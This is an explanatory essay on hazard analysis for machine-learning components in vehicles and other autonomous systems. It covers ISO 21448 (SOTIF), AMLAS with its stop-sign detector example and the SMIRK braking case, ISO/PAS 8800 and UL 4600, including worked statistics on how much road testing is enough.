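# Hazard analysis for machine learning components: ISO 21448, AMLAS and UL 4600

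## Hazard analysis and hazards that arise without a fault (ISO 21448)

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that covers how a product could hurt people, how likely that is and what to do about it. Engineers developed its methods for machines whose designers had written down what each part should do. Molloy and McDermid (2022) point out in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that developers do not explicitly specify the behaviour of a machine-learned model, which instead results from training on data. Such a model can cause harm even when it works exactly as built.

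ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a fault. AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, explains how to turn a system's hazards into requirements for a learned model. UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case of an autonomous product. All three rely on a few older concepts.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that brakes hard with nothing in front of it. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and residual risk is what remains after engineers have applied all their controls. The hazard log is the maintained record of each hazard, its causes, controls, evidence, owner and status. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. An invented log entry for a car with automatic emergency braking might look like this:

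| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Emergency braking in moving traffic with no obstacle ahead |
| Possible harm | Rear-end collision, with injuries in either car |
| Causes | (a) Radar unit fails and reports a false object; (b) camera model classifies a shadow as a stopped car |
| Controls | Full braking only when radar and camera agree |
| Evidence | Replay of recorded drives; road test against a target of one event per 10 million km |
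| Owner | Safety lead, braking functions |
| Status | Open until the road test is complete |

Cause (a) is a malfunction, and the car industry has long had a standard for malfunctions. Cause (b) is harder to classify, because the camera and processor work and the software runs as written.

### Harm with every part working

ISO 26262 is the standard for malfunctions. Its users rate each hazardous event on severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability by the people involved (C0 to C3). Exposure means how often the car is in a situation where the event could do harm. Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a table in which the level follows the sum of the three numbers: ten gives D, nine C,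 eight B and seven A. Anything lower is labelled QM ("quality management") and carries no ASIL requirement.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls ISO 26262 "fault-oriented". Someone applying the standard looks for ways the car might deviate from its intended function and assumes that the function itself is safe. But a perception model, which turns sensor data into a description of the scene, can miss a pedestrian against a low sun even when no part is faulty, so an analyst looking only for faults would miss this hazard.

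The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote ISO 21448 to address this gap. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in a function's specification or performance that can lead to harm even when no part is broken. The draft circulated for a vote, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a car that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps. An insufficiency may cause no problems for years until a triggering condition occurs. A triggering condition is a circumstance in a scenario, such as an uncommon sign or low sun, that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

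ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, so engineers must consider a driver who stops paying attention while supervising a partly automated car. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, which in the 2021 draft includes fooling a hands-on-wheel sensor with a substitute hand. A second edition had reached the working-draft stage at ISO by July 2026.

### From specification to service

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises each of the nine clauses of the standard that cover the process. Engineers first specify what the function should do, which sensors it uses, and its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions such as road types, weather and speeds in which the system is designed to operate.

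Engineers then identify hazards. They may set a hazardous behaviour aside only if each hazard it can lead to is either controllable in general or harmless. Unintended braking cannot be set aside, because a driver close behind may be unable to avoid a crash, which may injure someone. For the remaining behaviours, engineers set an acceptance criterion for the residual risk. ISO 21448 lists several rationales for choosing one. For example, a manufacturer might argue that the function prevents more harm than it causes, or that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

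Engineers next search systematically for functional insufficiencies and their triggering conditions. If the risk looks too high, they modify the function. They can improve a sensor, restrict where the function operates, hand control back to the driver or make misuse harder, and after any such change they return to the specification. Once the design looks acceptable on paper, they draw up a test strategy, test known scenarios and search for unknown ones, for instance by long-term driving with a test fleet. A review of all the evidence leads to a recommendation on release. The final clause, new in the 2022 edition, covers the car in service. Manufacturers must monitor the field and check whether the residual-risk estimate they made at release still holds. Safety performance indicators are one tool for doing this.

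Behind the testing steps lies a division of scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, set out:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. A successful modification moves a scenario from Area 2 to Area 1. A test drive that reveals an unknown hazardous scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, which is progress because engineers can now work on it.

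### A pedestrian between parked cars

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) follows a hypothetical case from a hazard on the street to a requirement on training data. An automated car drives down a straight inner-city road with one lane in each direction and a row of parked vehicles alongside. A pedestrian is about to step out from between two of the parked vehicles.

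The analysis begins with the car's behaviour, without specifying how the car is built. The hazard is given as potential injury to vulnerable road users, though strictly injury is the harm, and its source is a car going too fast past a space hidden from its sensors. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to brake in time, and the hazardous event is the collision. The resulting safety goal is that the car must prevent collisions with vulnerable road users.

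They consider what could cause the behaviour only after this step. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. They trace this to the specification, which doesn't mention occluded areas even though the ODD contains many of them. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. Two possible remedies are to add occlusions to the car's model of the world and to require the car to respond competently to occluded road users as well as visible ones.

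The analysis so far would be the same for a car running on hand-written rules. Nolte and colleagues then suppose that learned models handle perception and decisions. In that case, the missing line in the specification becomes a gap in the range of inputs for which developers train the models, and the remedy becomes a dataset requirement: "The dataset for training the ML model must contain labeled occluded areas."

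The chain is easy to follow, and each step depends on the one before, but the last step lacks detail. The requirement doesn't specify the number of examples or the accuracy of the trained model. Even a model that recognises an occluded area perfectly will protect nobody unless another requirement makes the car slow down there. ISO/PAS 8800, a companion specification on AI in road vehicles, assumes the system-level analysis is already done, and Nolte and colleagues consider the link between the two levels unfinished.

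### Guide words for perception

The pedestrian case starts from a scenario that somebody had already thought of. To find others, engineers can use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which analysts take each flow in a plant and ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it, or none. Molloy and McDermid adapt the guide words to perception systems. They drop "before" and "after", add "intermittent", and end up with ten. Five of them, with examples mostly from real systems:

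| Guide word | Deviation in perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant element | Pedestrians partly hidden by trees at a crossing |
| As well as | Reports an element that is not there | Cloud formation shown as a crossing truck |
| Other than | Puts an element in the wrong class | Moon taken for an amber traffic light |
| Late | Identifies an element too late for safe behaviour | Pedestrian identified 1.2 seconds before impact |
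| Intermittent | Finds an element in some images only, or keeps changing its class | The same pedestrian, repeatedly reclassified |

The last two rows come from the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's software at the time discarded an object's past trajectory whenever it reclassified the object, so at one point it predicted that Herzberg would move along the turning lanes when she was crossing the road. If the software had kept the trajectory, the reclassifications might not have been dangerous. The guide word leads an analyst to the deviation, but the analyst needs to know the design to see why it matters.

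An analyst can find triggering conditions through the "causes" column of the study. For example, lane centring keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Applying "less" to its recognition of lane markings gives a deviation in which the car recognises fewer markings than the road has. The car may then drift across lanes on a motorway, or into oncoming traffic on a smaller road. Molloy and McDermid list four causes: a malfunctioning camera, a camera value out of range, incorrect interpretation of the camera data, and environmental factors that obscure the markings. The malfunctioning camera falls under ISO 26262. For environmental factors, the analyst should list specific ones, such as snow, worn paint or glare on a wet road, and log each as a candidate triggering condition.

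"Incorrect interpretation" is less helpful. It recurs in many rows of the published tables and means only that the model got it wrong. Finding out which images a learned model gets wrong takes testing, and a guide word can at best suggest where to test. The authors also warn of a combinatorial explosion as functions, parameters, guide words and driving situations multiply. They advise analysts to choose a suitable level of detail and to note where a guide word repeats an earlier result.

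### How much event-free driving is enough

Guide words help with scenarios that people can imagine. The traditional way to find the rest is to drive a long distance and observe what happens. The distance required depends on the target, which in the log entry above is no more than one unintended braking per 10 million km.

Call the rate of events per kilometre *r* and the distance driven *d*. If events occur independently and at a constant average rate, the number of them in distance *d* follows a Poisson distribution with mean *r* × *d*. The probability of seeing none at all is then e^(−*r* × *d*). A car that only just misses the target could get through the test by luck, and testers want to keep the chance of that small. For a confidence level *C* it should be no more than 1 − *C*:

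e^(−*r* × *d*) ≤ 1 − *C*, and therefore *d* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

If *r* is one event per 10 million km and *C* is 95%, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the shortest possible test is about 30 million km with no events. If testers decide beforehand to allow one event, the distance rises to about 47 million km.

Good systems can also fail the test. A car with half the permitted rate of events has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million km without one, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about a quarter of the time. Betschinske and colleagues explain that testers must restart the count after an event rather than drive a bit further, because extending the test gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

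A lower confidence level shortens the required drive. The example in ISO 21448 uses 67%, which here would require about 11 million km, compared with 46 million km at 99%. Betschinske and colleagues give the ratio between these two distances as 4.6, but the formula gives about 4.2. Their figure fits a lower level of 63% instead of 67%. ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level, which leaves much to the manufacturer's judgement. Highly automated cars have much stricter targets, and the same calculation gives distances too long to drive.

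All this evidence concerns one version of one car on one mix of roads. The derivation assumed a constant rate, and a model update may change the rate. Even small software changes can shift behaviour substantially, as Betschinske and colleagues note, and it is especially hard to argue that the effects of retraining a neural network are confined to one part of the system. If only the software has changed, engineers can replay old sensor recordings through the new version, provided they have validated the replay. New sensors, or the same sensors mounted elsewhere, require a full road test again. On a new route, even an unchanged car meets tunnels, trams or low sun at frequencies that the test never sampled, so 30 million km on motorways provides very little evidence about how it will perform in a city centre.

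### Ways to shorten the drive

Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce the required driving distance, using unintended braking as their example. The most straightforward relies on the fact that most unintended braking hurts nobody. Harm occurs only if another car is close behind, its driver cannot avoid a collision, and the collision is severe enough to injure someone. If *A* is the acceptable rate of harm, the acceptable rate of unintended braking is *A* divided by the product of those three conditional probabilities. Suppose the product is 0.05. The car may then brake without cause twenty times as often as it may cause harm, and a target of one *harm* per 10 million km requires 1.5 million km of event-free driving instead of 30 million. The arithmetic is sound, and Betschinske and colleagues find no major missing step, but the saving is valid only if the three probabilities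 are accurate, and for automated cars they can depend on how the car itself drives.

Betschinske and colleagues reasonably conclude that a change of statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test. Sequential testing lets testers evaluate the data as they arrive and continue the test after an event. But it would require less driving than the minimum event-free distance at 99% confidence only if testers accepted a chance of roughly 92% or more of failing a system good enough to pass. Bayesian methods start from a prior belief about the event rate and update it with the driving data. One widely used prior would reduce the 30 million km to about 19 million without any new evidence about the car.

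Methods that learn from precursors to crashes are more promising. Extreme value analysis estimates crash frequency from the distribution of near misses, which are far more common than crashes. In studies by Åsljung and colleagues, it needed much less driving than the standard test and gave results consistent with traffic statistics, though the results depended heavily on the chosen measure of closeness to a crash. Scenario-based testing, in simulation or on a test track, has wide support as the future of validation, but it has no agreed threshold for sufficient coverage and no conversion from scenarios passed to kilometres driven. The review concludes that none of the ten methods has both broad acceptance and a full set of rules for valid use, and that none can replace road testing altogether.

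### Scenarios nobody has listed

Every technique described so far either needs a list of scenarios or counts kilometres instead, and neither approach eliminates Area 3. Nolte and colleagues assume that developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet. Betschinske and colleagues add that collecting more data may never achieve full coverage, because the way a fleet gathers data can permanently exclude some situations.

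A long drive is valuable because it bounds the *total* rate of events from unlisted scenarios, but it gives little information about what those scenarios are. If a hundred different rare situations each make the car brake without cause once per billion kilometres, together they produce one event per 10 million km, exactly the target. A 30-million-km test would on average reveal three of them. Engineers could fix all three and update the log, but 97% of the original risk would remain, all from situations missing from the log. If the risk instead comes from two or three common situations, the same test and repairs would remove most of it. Nobody knows in advance which case applies to a given car, though a run of test events that never repeat would suggest many rare situations.

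Engineers can therefore make only a statistical claim to have dealt with the unknown hazardous scenarios, and that claim applies to the roads and software version they tested. This is also why the activities ISO 21448 requires continue after release. Nolte and colleagues go further, arguing that a good safety culture must allow for grounding the fleet on the basis of field data in severe cases.

### Which AI components need the analysis

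Engineers still have to decide which components need this analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, argue that engineers misuse the QM label in ISO 26262, which seems to offer a way to filter components. In their example, a perception component checks whether the car is on a road suitable for hands-off motorway driving. The component mistakes a similar road next to the motorway for the motorway itself, so the car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then leaves its lane and hits something.

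In the malfunction analysis, the authors rate unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which sums to six and gives QM. They add that the driver is responsible for activating the function in the right place. The ISO 21448 screen does not use exposure, and it retains a hazard if severity and controllability are both above zero. (The authors write "or" in some places and "and" in others; the summary by Betschinske and colleagues supports "and".) With the same severity and controllability ratings, the component is therefore exempt under ISO 26262 but needs a residual-risk assessment under ISO 21448.

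The example shows that a component labelled QM can still cause harm. It does not show how often this happens, because it is a single constructed case and the authors assume that its residual risk exceeds the acceptable level. They conclude that *any* AI perception component must undergo a full SOTIF assessment whatever its label, which is a lot of analysis to require on this evidence.

Nolte and colleagues argue that standards and research separate "AI" problems from the rest too strictly, and that many of the difficulties come from the open world in which the car drives, whatever technology it uses. They would therefore have engineers analyse hazardous behaviour first, then ask whether a broken part, a weak sensor, a gap in the specification or a learned model could produce it. In the hands-off case, engineers would log leaving the lane with nobody's hands on the wheel from the start, and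 would analyse the road-checking component because that behaviour depends on it. This seems the better filter, because it includes the component Abbaspour and colleagues worry about and excludes any learned model whose errors cannot lead to hazardous behaviour. However, it relies on somebody tracing each behaviour to the components behind it, and Nolte and colleagues concede that there is not yet a comprehensive method for doing so that is connected to the needs of AI.

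## From system hazard to requirements on a learned model (AMLAS)

Once engineers have traced a hazardous behaviour to a learned model, they have to decide how well the model must perform. The example of the pedestrian between parked cars did not cover this step. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a procedure for turning the hazard into a numerical requirement on the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) published the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revised it and worked through an example about stop signs.

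A team goes through the six stages while it develops the model:

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the ML component | Safety requirements on the ML component |
| 2. ML safety requirements | Requirements from stage 1 | ML safety requirements on the model; results of validating them |
| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | Data requirements; separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification; a log of how the team made them |
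| 4. Learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | The chosen model; development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | ML safety requirements; the model; verification data | Verification results and the reasons for the tests |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system and its environment | Integration test results; a log of expected errors (2021) or of assumptions (2025) |

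Each stage also produces part of a safety case. AMLAS supplies a template of claims, and the team fills in the blanks and attaches its evidence. The process is iterative, so if verification shows that the model misses signs in fog, the team may have to go back and collect more data or change the requirements.

### From a missed sign to three numbers

Stage 1 begins with the requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole car. In the example, the car must obey all traffic signs, and Paterson and colleagues concentrate on stop signs. A car that misses one may enter a junction at speed.

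The first step is to decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs the car is likely to meet in 1,000 miles gives the permitted probability of missing any one of them. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the next step is to work out how many of those frames the detector must find the sign in. It must also find the sign from far enough away for the car to stop without braking hard.

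The result is three requirements on the detector:

- **SR1:** it must find a stop sign on the car's planned path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 m.
- **SR2:** in each frame, the probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none must be below 1%.
- **SR3:** it must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

SR2 guards against needless stops, which can cause rear-end collisions. SR3 matters because a sign may apply only to some of the traffic, such as cars leaving a motorway.

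The figures are illustrative. Paterson and colleagues describe the reasoning without giving the calculation, and each figure depends on assumptions about the rest of the car. A car braking gently at 2 m/s² needs about 80 m to stop from 40 mph but 180 m from 60 mph, so SR1 would be too weak on a fast road. At ten frames a second, a detector that only just meets SR2 would report a false sign every ten seconds on average, which is tolerable only if a later component requires the same detection in several frames before braking.

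The three requirements do not mention machine learning and would apply to any kind of detector. Hawkins and colleagues also tell engineers to account for any backup, such as a second component or a human supervisor, when deciding how strict the model's requirements should be.

### One score for three requirements

Stage 2 turns these into requirements that the team can test on the model itself. At least one must cover performance, and at least one must cover robustness, meaning performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data.

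The example measures performance by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. The detector attaches a confidence to each report, and lowering the minimum confidence for a report to count raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. mAP is the mean of average precision over the classes of object, so the two are equal when stop signs are the only class. A report is correct only if the detector's box overlaps the true box enough, usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

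Paterson and colleagues set two ML safety requirements. MLR1 is an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. MLR2 is that this score must hold across the following conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of sign obscured | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to sign | None, minor, severe |

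They describe mAP as a weighted combination of the three requirements but warn that a single value rarely works as a safety threshold. This warning applies to their own example. Suppose a detector finds 90% of signs with no false reports and never finds the other 10%. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes MLR1, but it fails SR1.

A second detector can fail SR2 instead. Given 1,000 frames with a sign and 1,000 without, it might find all the signs but also report 50 false ones in the empty frames, with confidences spread evenly among those of the real signs. Its average precision would be about 0.95, yet it would report a false sign in 5% of the empty frames. Raising the confidence threshold until that rate fell to 1% would leave it detecting only a fifth of the real signs.

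SR3 has a different problem, because IoU compares boxes in the image, not positions on the road. Suppose the car estimates distance from apparent size. For a sign 80 m away, a box that is 10% too narrow and 10% too short can still have an IoU of 0.81, well above the common threshold of 0.5, but it puts the sign about 9 m too far away. Paterson and colleagues recognise the need to connect the two measures, and propose to show that an overlap too poor for the mAP also violates the distance requirement. The safety case needs the converse, that any box with an acceptable overlap puts the sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

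The simplest fix is to test recall, false reports and position separately, at the confidence threshold the car will use. Paterson and colleagues do something close to this later, when they compare misses with false reports to choose between trained models, and when they return to SR1, SR2 and SR3 at deployment. But a team that relied on MLR1 until then would discover the problem late. To check the ML safety requirements in Stage 2, experts review them or the team simulates a system that meets them. A simulation would reveal the problem if the team tried detectors like the ones above, which only just satisfy the requirement.

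### Misses that come in runs

Even a detector that meets SR1 may be unsafe. If it misses the sign in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in five successive frames is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. But fog or a branch that hides a sign in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose one sign in twenty is in dense fog, and the detector misses it in every frame but finds every other sign in every frame. With equal numbers of frames per sign, the detector still succeeds in 95% of frames and meets SR1, but the car fails to stop at one stop sign in twenty.

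Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector with 80% accuracy on single frames, in a car that acts on the majority result from a series of frames. If errors were independent, the majority of five frames would be wrong about 6% of the time. If all five frames shared the same cause of error, the majority would be wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single frame. A limit on how often the detector misses a pedestrian in several consecutive frames, or in several out of five, would guard against shared errors better than any limit on the average error per frame.

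### Data for 1,728 combinations

In stage 3 the team writes data requirements for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The example's images come from Germany, so the team must remove signs not used on UK roads. Each labelled box must enclose the entire stop sign, including any hidden part. The team also wants equal numbers of each type of sign, and merges the rare wildlife warnings into one class to bring the numbers closer.

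Completeness is the hardest of the four, because the data must cover every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2. Those conditions give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations before the team removes the impossible ones. To show 95% recall with 95% confidence in a single combination, the team would need 59 independent sightings without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. All 1,728 combinations would need about 100,000 sightings, and successive frames of the same sign do not count as separate sightings.

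Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems. Their road-sign example has 16,856 combinations. They ask the team to identify the gaps in coverage and explain why those gaps do not matter. This will be hardest for combinations of difficult conditions, which matter most, because they are rare in ordinary driving data. In the 2025 example, the team finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

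MLR2 also does not specify whether the detector must reach 0.90 on each combination or only on all combinations pooled. If 2% of the test images show dense fog, a detector that finds nothing in those images loses only about 0.02 from its pooled score.

In stage 4, the developers train many candidate models, compare them on the internal test data and record the reasons for their choice. In stage 5, engineers independent of the developers test the chosen model on data the developers have never seen, with extra weight on difficult cases. For the stop-sign detector, these engineers add artificial fog until the mAP drops below 0.90, which happens at 0.5 on an illustrative fog scale. If fog on the car's roads stays below that level, they can argue that the model is robust to it. Because this test covers only fog, Paterson and colleagues also add images that combine fog with low light and partly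 hidden signs.

### A log of errors and a log of assumptions

Stage 6 puts the model into the car. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the team reruns the verification on that computer.

The two versions of AMLAS differ in the log they require here. In 2021 it was an erroneous behaviour log, in which the team predicts wrong outputs from the model and wrong inputs to it, so that the rest of the system can tolerate them. The 2025 version has a deployment assumptions log instead, which records what must stay true about the hardware, software, sensors and operating environment. Each can feed the system's hazard log, as these invented entries show:

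| | Erroneous behaviour log (2021) | Deployment assumptions log (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Detector loses half-hidden signs for several frames | Fog stays below the level at which the mAP drops under 0.90 |
| Effect on the hazard log | Adds a cause to "car enters junction without stopping", and calls for a control | Adds a condition to the evidence for that hazard; the entry reopens if monitoring shows the condition no longer holds |

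The difference is partly in emphasis. Hawkins and colleagues already wanted teams to monitor assumptions and link any violation to the system's hazards, and Paterson and colleagues still want a way to recover when the model performs badly in use. But an error can occur while every assumption holds. A team that kept only the newer log could lose track of weaknesses it had already found in testing, so it would do better to keep both logs.

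### SMIRK, an emergency-braking system

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS independently of its developers and published the whole safety case, with all 34 documents the guidance prescribes. SMIRK is a system that brakes for pedestrians and exists only in a simulator. Its ODD is a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a learned model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. In a hazard workshop, the team identified two hazards, failing to detect a pedestrian and braking unnecessarily, and they set separate numerical limits for false negatives and false positives.

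The separate limits were useful because average precision alone did not show how often the model made each kind of error. On verification images within 80 m, the model had an average precision of 0.99 but produced false positives in 0.21% of images, about double the permitted 0.1%. For partly hidden pedestrians in the internal test data, average precision was 0.92, which would pass a threshold like MLR1, but recall was only 78%.

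To reduce the false positives, the team added a second learned model to filter out images unlike the training data. Within 80 m, false positives fell from 330 to 23, but missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. About 92% of the additional misses involved the only adult man in the verification data, a construction worker. The training data contained no construction workers, so the filter may have rejected him for his clothes. The erroneous behaviour log covers hidden pedestrians, distant children and the filter's poor performance at close range, but not the missed construction worker.

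SMIRK also requires that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the model misses a pedestrian in at most one frame. When Borg and colleagues tested this, however, they allowed 3% of sequences to fail instead of 1%. With the filter on, 2.3% of sequences in the verification data fail, so SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit in the requirement.

In the simulator, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for the cones, spheres and other shapes in 13 further scenarios. The team chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations so that every *pair* of settings appeared at least once. This keeps the number of tests manageable but can miss a hazard that requires three conditions together. The results provide little evidence about real roads, but the work shows that an outside team can carry out AMLAS in full and that publishing the evidence lets others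 find mistakes in it.

### Wildfires and prostate cancer

Paterson and colleagues also report a full application of AMLAS to a satellite system that detects wildfires and sends alerts. The safety argument centres on two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one, and traces how they are controlled through the stages. Murray Ireland of the space company Craft Prospect, quoted in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, says the mission was simulated. Paterson and colleagues give no detection rates, so the case is mainly evidence that a team can build the argument.

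The prostate-cancer case is more instructive because the tool, which helps clinicians with diagnosis, is in clinical use as well as in trials. Deployment revealed a hazardous condition that the designers had not identified: "True positive classification but under-annotated tissue map". In this condition, the tool correctly reports cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue. A test that counts only correct classifications would record this as a success, although a clinician relying on the map might underestimate the extent of the disease. The team revisited its original hazard analysis as a result.

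### What AMLAS takes as given

The prostate case shows the main limit of AMLAS. Its safety case explicitly assumes that the system safety process has identified the right requirements for the ML component. If the hazard analysis missed something, the team can complete all six stages without finding it. Stage 2 offers some protection, since Hawkins and colleagues require a safety analysis of the model's outputs and want any new failure modes fed back to the system level. But this depends on someone recognising that an output could be harmful.

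Paterson and colleagues reply that teams must pair AMLAS with guidance on the wider system, such as ISO 21448 or SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments). Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous* describes SACE, also from York, as a process for creating a safety case for a whole autonomous system. The reply is reasonable, because analysing a detector alone could not determine how many missed stop signs are acceptable. How wide the system analysis should be is a separate question. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) argue in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* that safety assurance often concentrates on technical measures and takes too narrow a view of the people and organisations around the technology. An autonomous ship, for example, also depends on ports.

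AMLAS also centres on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Researchers have applied it to a reinforcement learning system, which learned from rewards for good outcomes to recommend treatment doses for sepsis. The first two stages of AMLAS were a significant challenge, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work together to define unsafe treatment. Paterson and colleagues say that other kinds of learning need further work, and language models are not their main concern. They also list how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question, a problem that affects their own stop-sign example.

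### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

The car industry now has its own specification for this work, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. By February 2026 ISO had marked it for revision.

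*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, applies the specification to the same stop-sign detector. Hawkins is also the lead author of the 2021 AMLAS guidance, which helps explain why the two methods match closely. The use case covers errors from functional insufficiencies and leaves hardware failures to other analyses. SR1 and SR3 keep their figures, but SR2 now states that where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the detector must be right in more than 99% of such frames, which is essentially the original requirement. It could also mean that the detector must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence. Under that reading, a detector that reported a false sign in every frame with 98% confidence would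 comply. A developer and a tester could therefore read SR2 differently and both believe that the model had passed.

ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific about what developers must report to the vehicle's engineers. They must report any failure to fully meet the AI safety requirements, and any requirement the system meets for only part of its input range. They must also list the known insufficiencies and the inputs they affect. For the stop-sign detector, the list would include "misses half-hidden signs in fog", and the vehicle's engineers could then slow the car in fog or restrict where it drives.

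## Keeping the hazard log complete and current (UL 4600)

UL 4600 is a standard for checking that the whole safety case for a driverless car leaves no hazard out and stays true once the cars carry passengers. A list of one detector's known weaknesses is a small part of that case. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards body, publishes the standard, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University was the lead technical contributor.

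Koopman explains in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that UL 4600 covers the safety case and not the product, so developers may use whatever sensors and software they like. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a hazard log but accepts any reasonable method of listing the hazards. The current edition (UL, 2023) does not set an acceptable level of risk, which it treats as out of scope, so developers must define "safe" themselves and argue that the car meets their definition. In principle, two developers could both conform with risk limits that differ by a factor of ten.

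The safety case has to cover the vehicle and everything else its safety relies on, such as maps, remote services and maintenance. The safety case is for driving without human supervision, so it does not cover whether a supervisor would be alert enough to take over. That question is much of what matters for the hands-off motorway function discussed earlier.

UL 4600 also considers the total risk from all hazards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that users of ISO 26262 typically rate hazards one at a time and consider a car safe once no single hazard carries an unreasonable risk. But small risks add up, so if a log has 200 hazards and each allows one injury per 100 million km, the car may injure someone every 500,000 km.

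The second edition followed in March 2022 and, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements on faults, hazards and risks. The third edition, published in March 2023, added autonomous trucks. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's web store still listed UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent edition.

### Prompt elements

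The core of UL 4600 is a series of numbered clauses, each with a list of prompt elements that a safety case must consider. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, give the five labels a prompt can carry: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. Some prompts concern method:

| Prompt | Subject | What the developer should do |
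|---|---|---|
| 6.1.1.3.a (highly recommended) | Hazards and risk | Add up the risks of the whole product |
| 6.5.1.3 (highly recommended) | Risk after controls | Estimate it from early-warning measures, then compare the estimates with what happened |
| 14.6.2.2 | Software updates | Consider whether the SPIs need to change too |

The most relevant example for machine learning is clause 8.4.1, on perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes this clause as it stood in the draft that went to a vote before the first edition. The draft required a developer who claimed that perception worked acceptably to report at least the false negative and false positive rates. Mean average precision alone, as in the first ML safety requirement of the AMLAS stop-sign example, would not have been enough.

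Other items on the list are specific situations that a team might forget. Mobility Engineering Tech mentions lightning striking a moving vehicle, and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Koopman describes the list as a collection of "Did you think of that?" questions, and says that developers only have to act on the ones that matter, though they must consider all of them. They will often exclude a situation from the ODD, and must then argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk.

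UL gives the example of a developer whose ODD excludes snow but who must still plan for snow that nobody forecast. The car stops in its lane, and the developer argues with evidence that snow is rare enough where the cars operate for the occasional stop to be acceptable.

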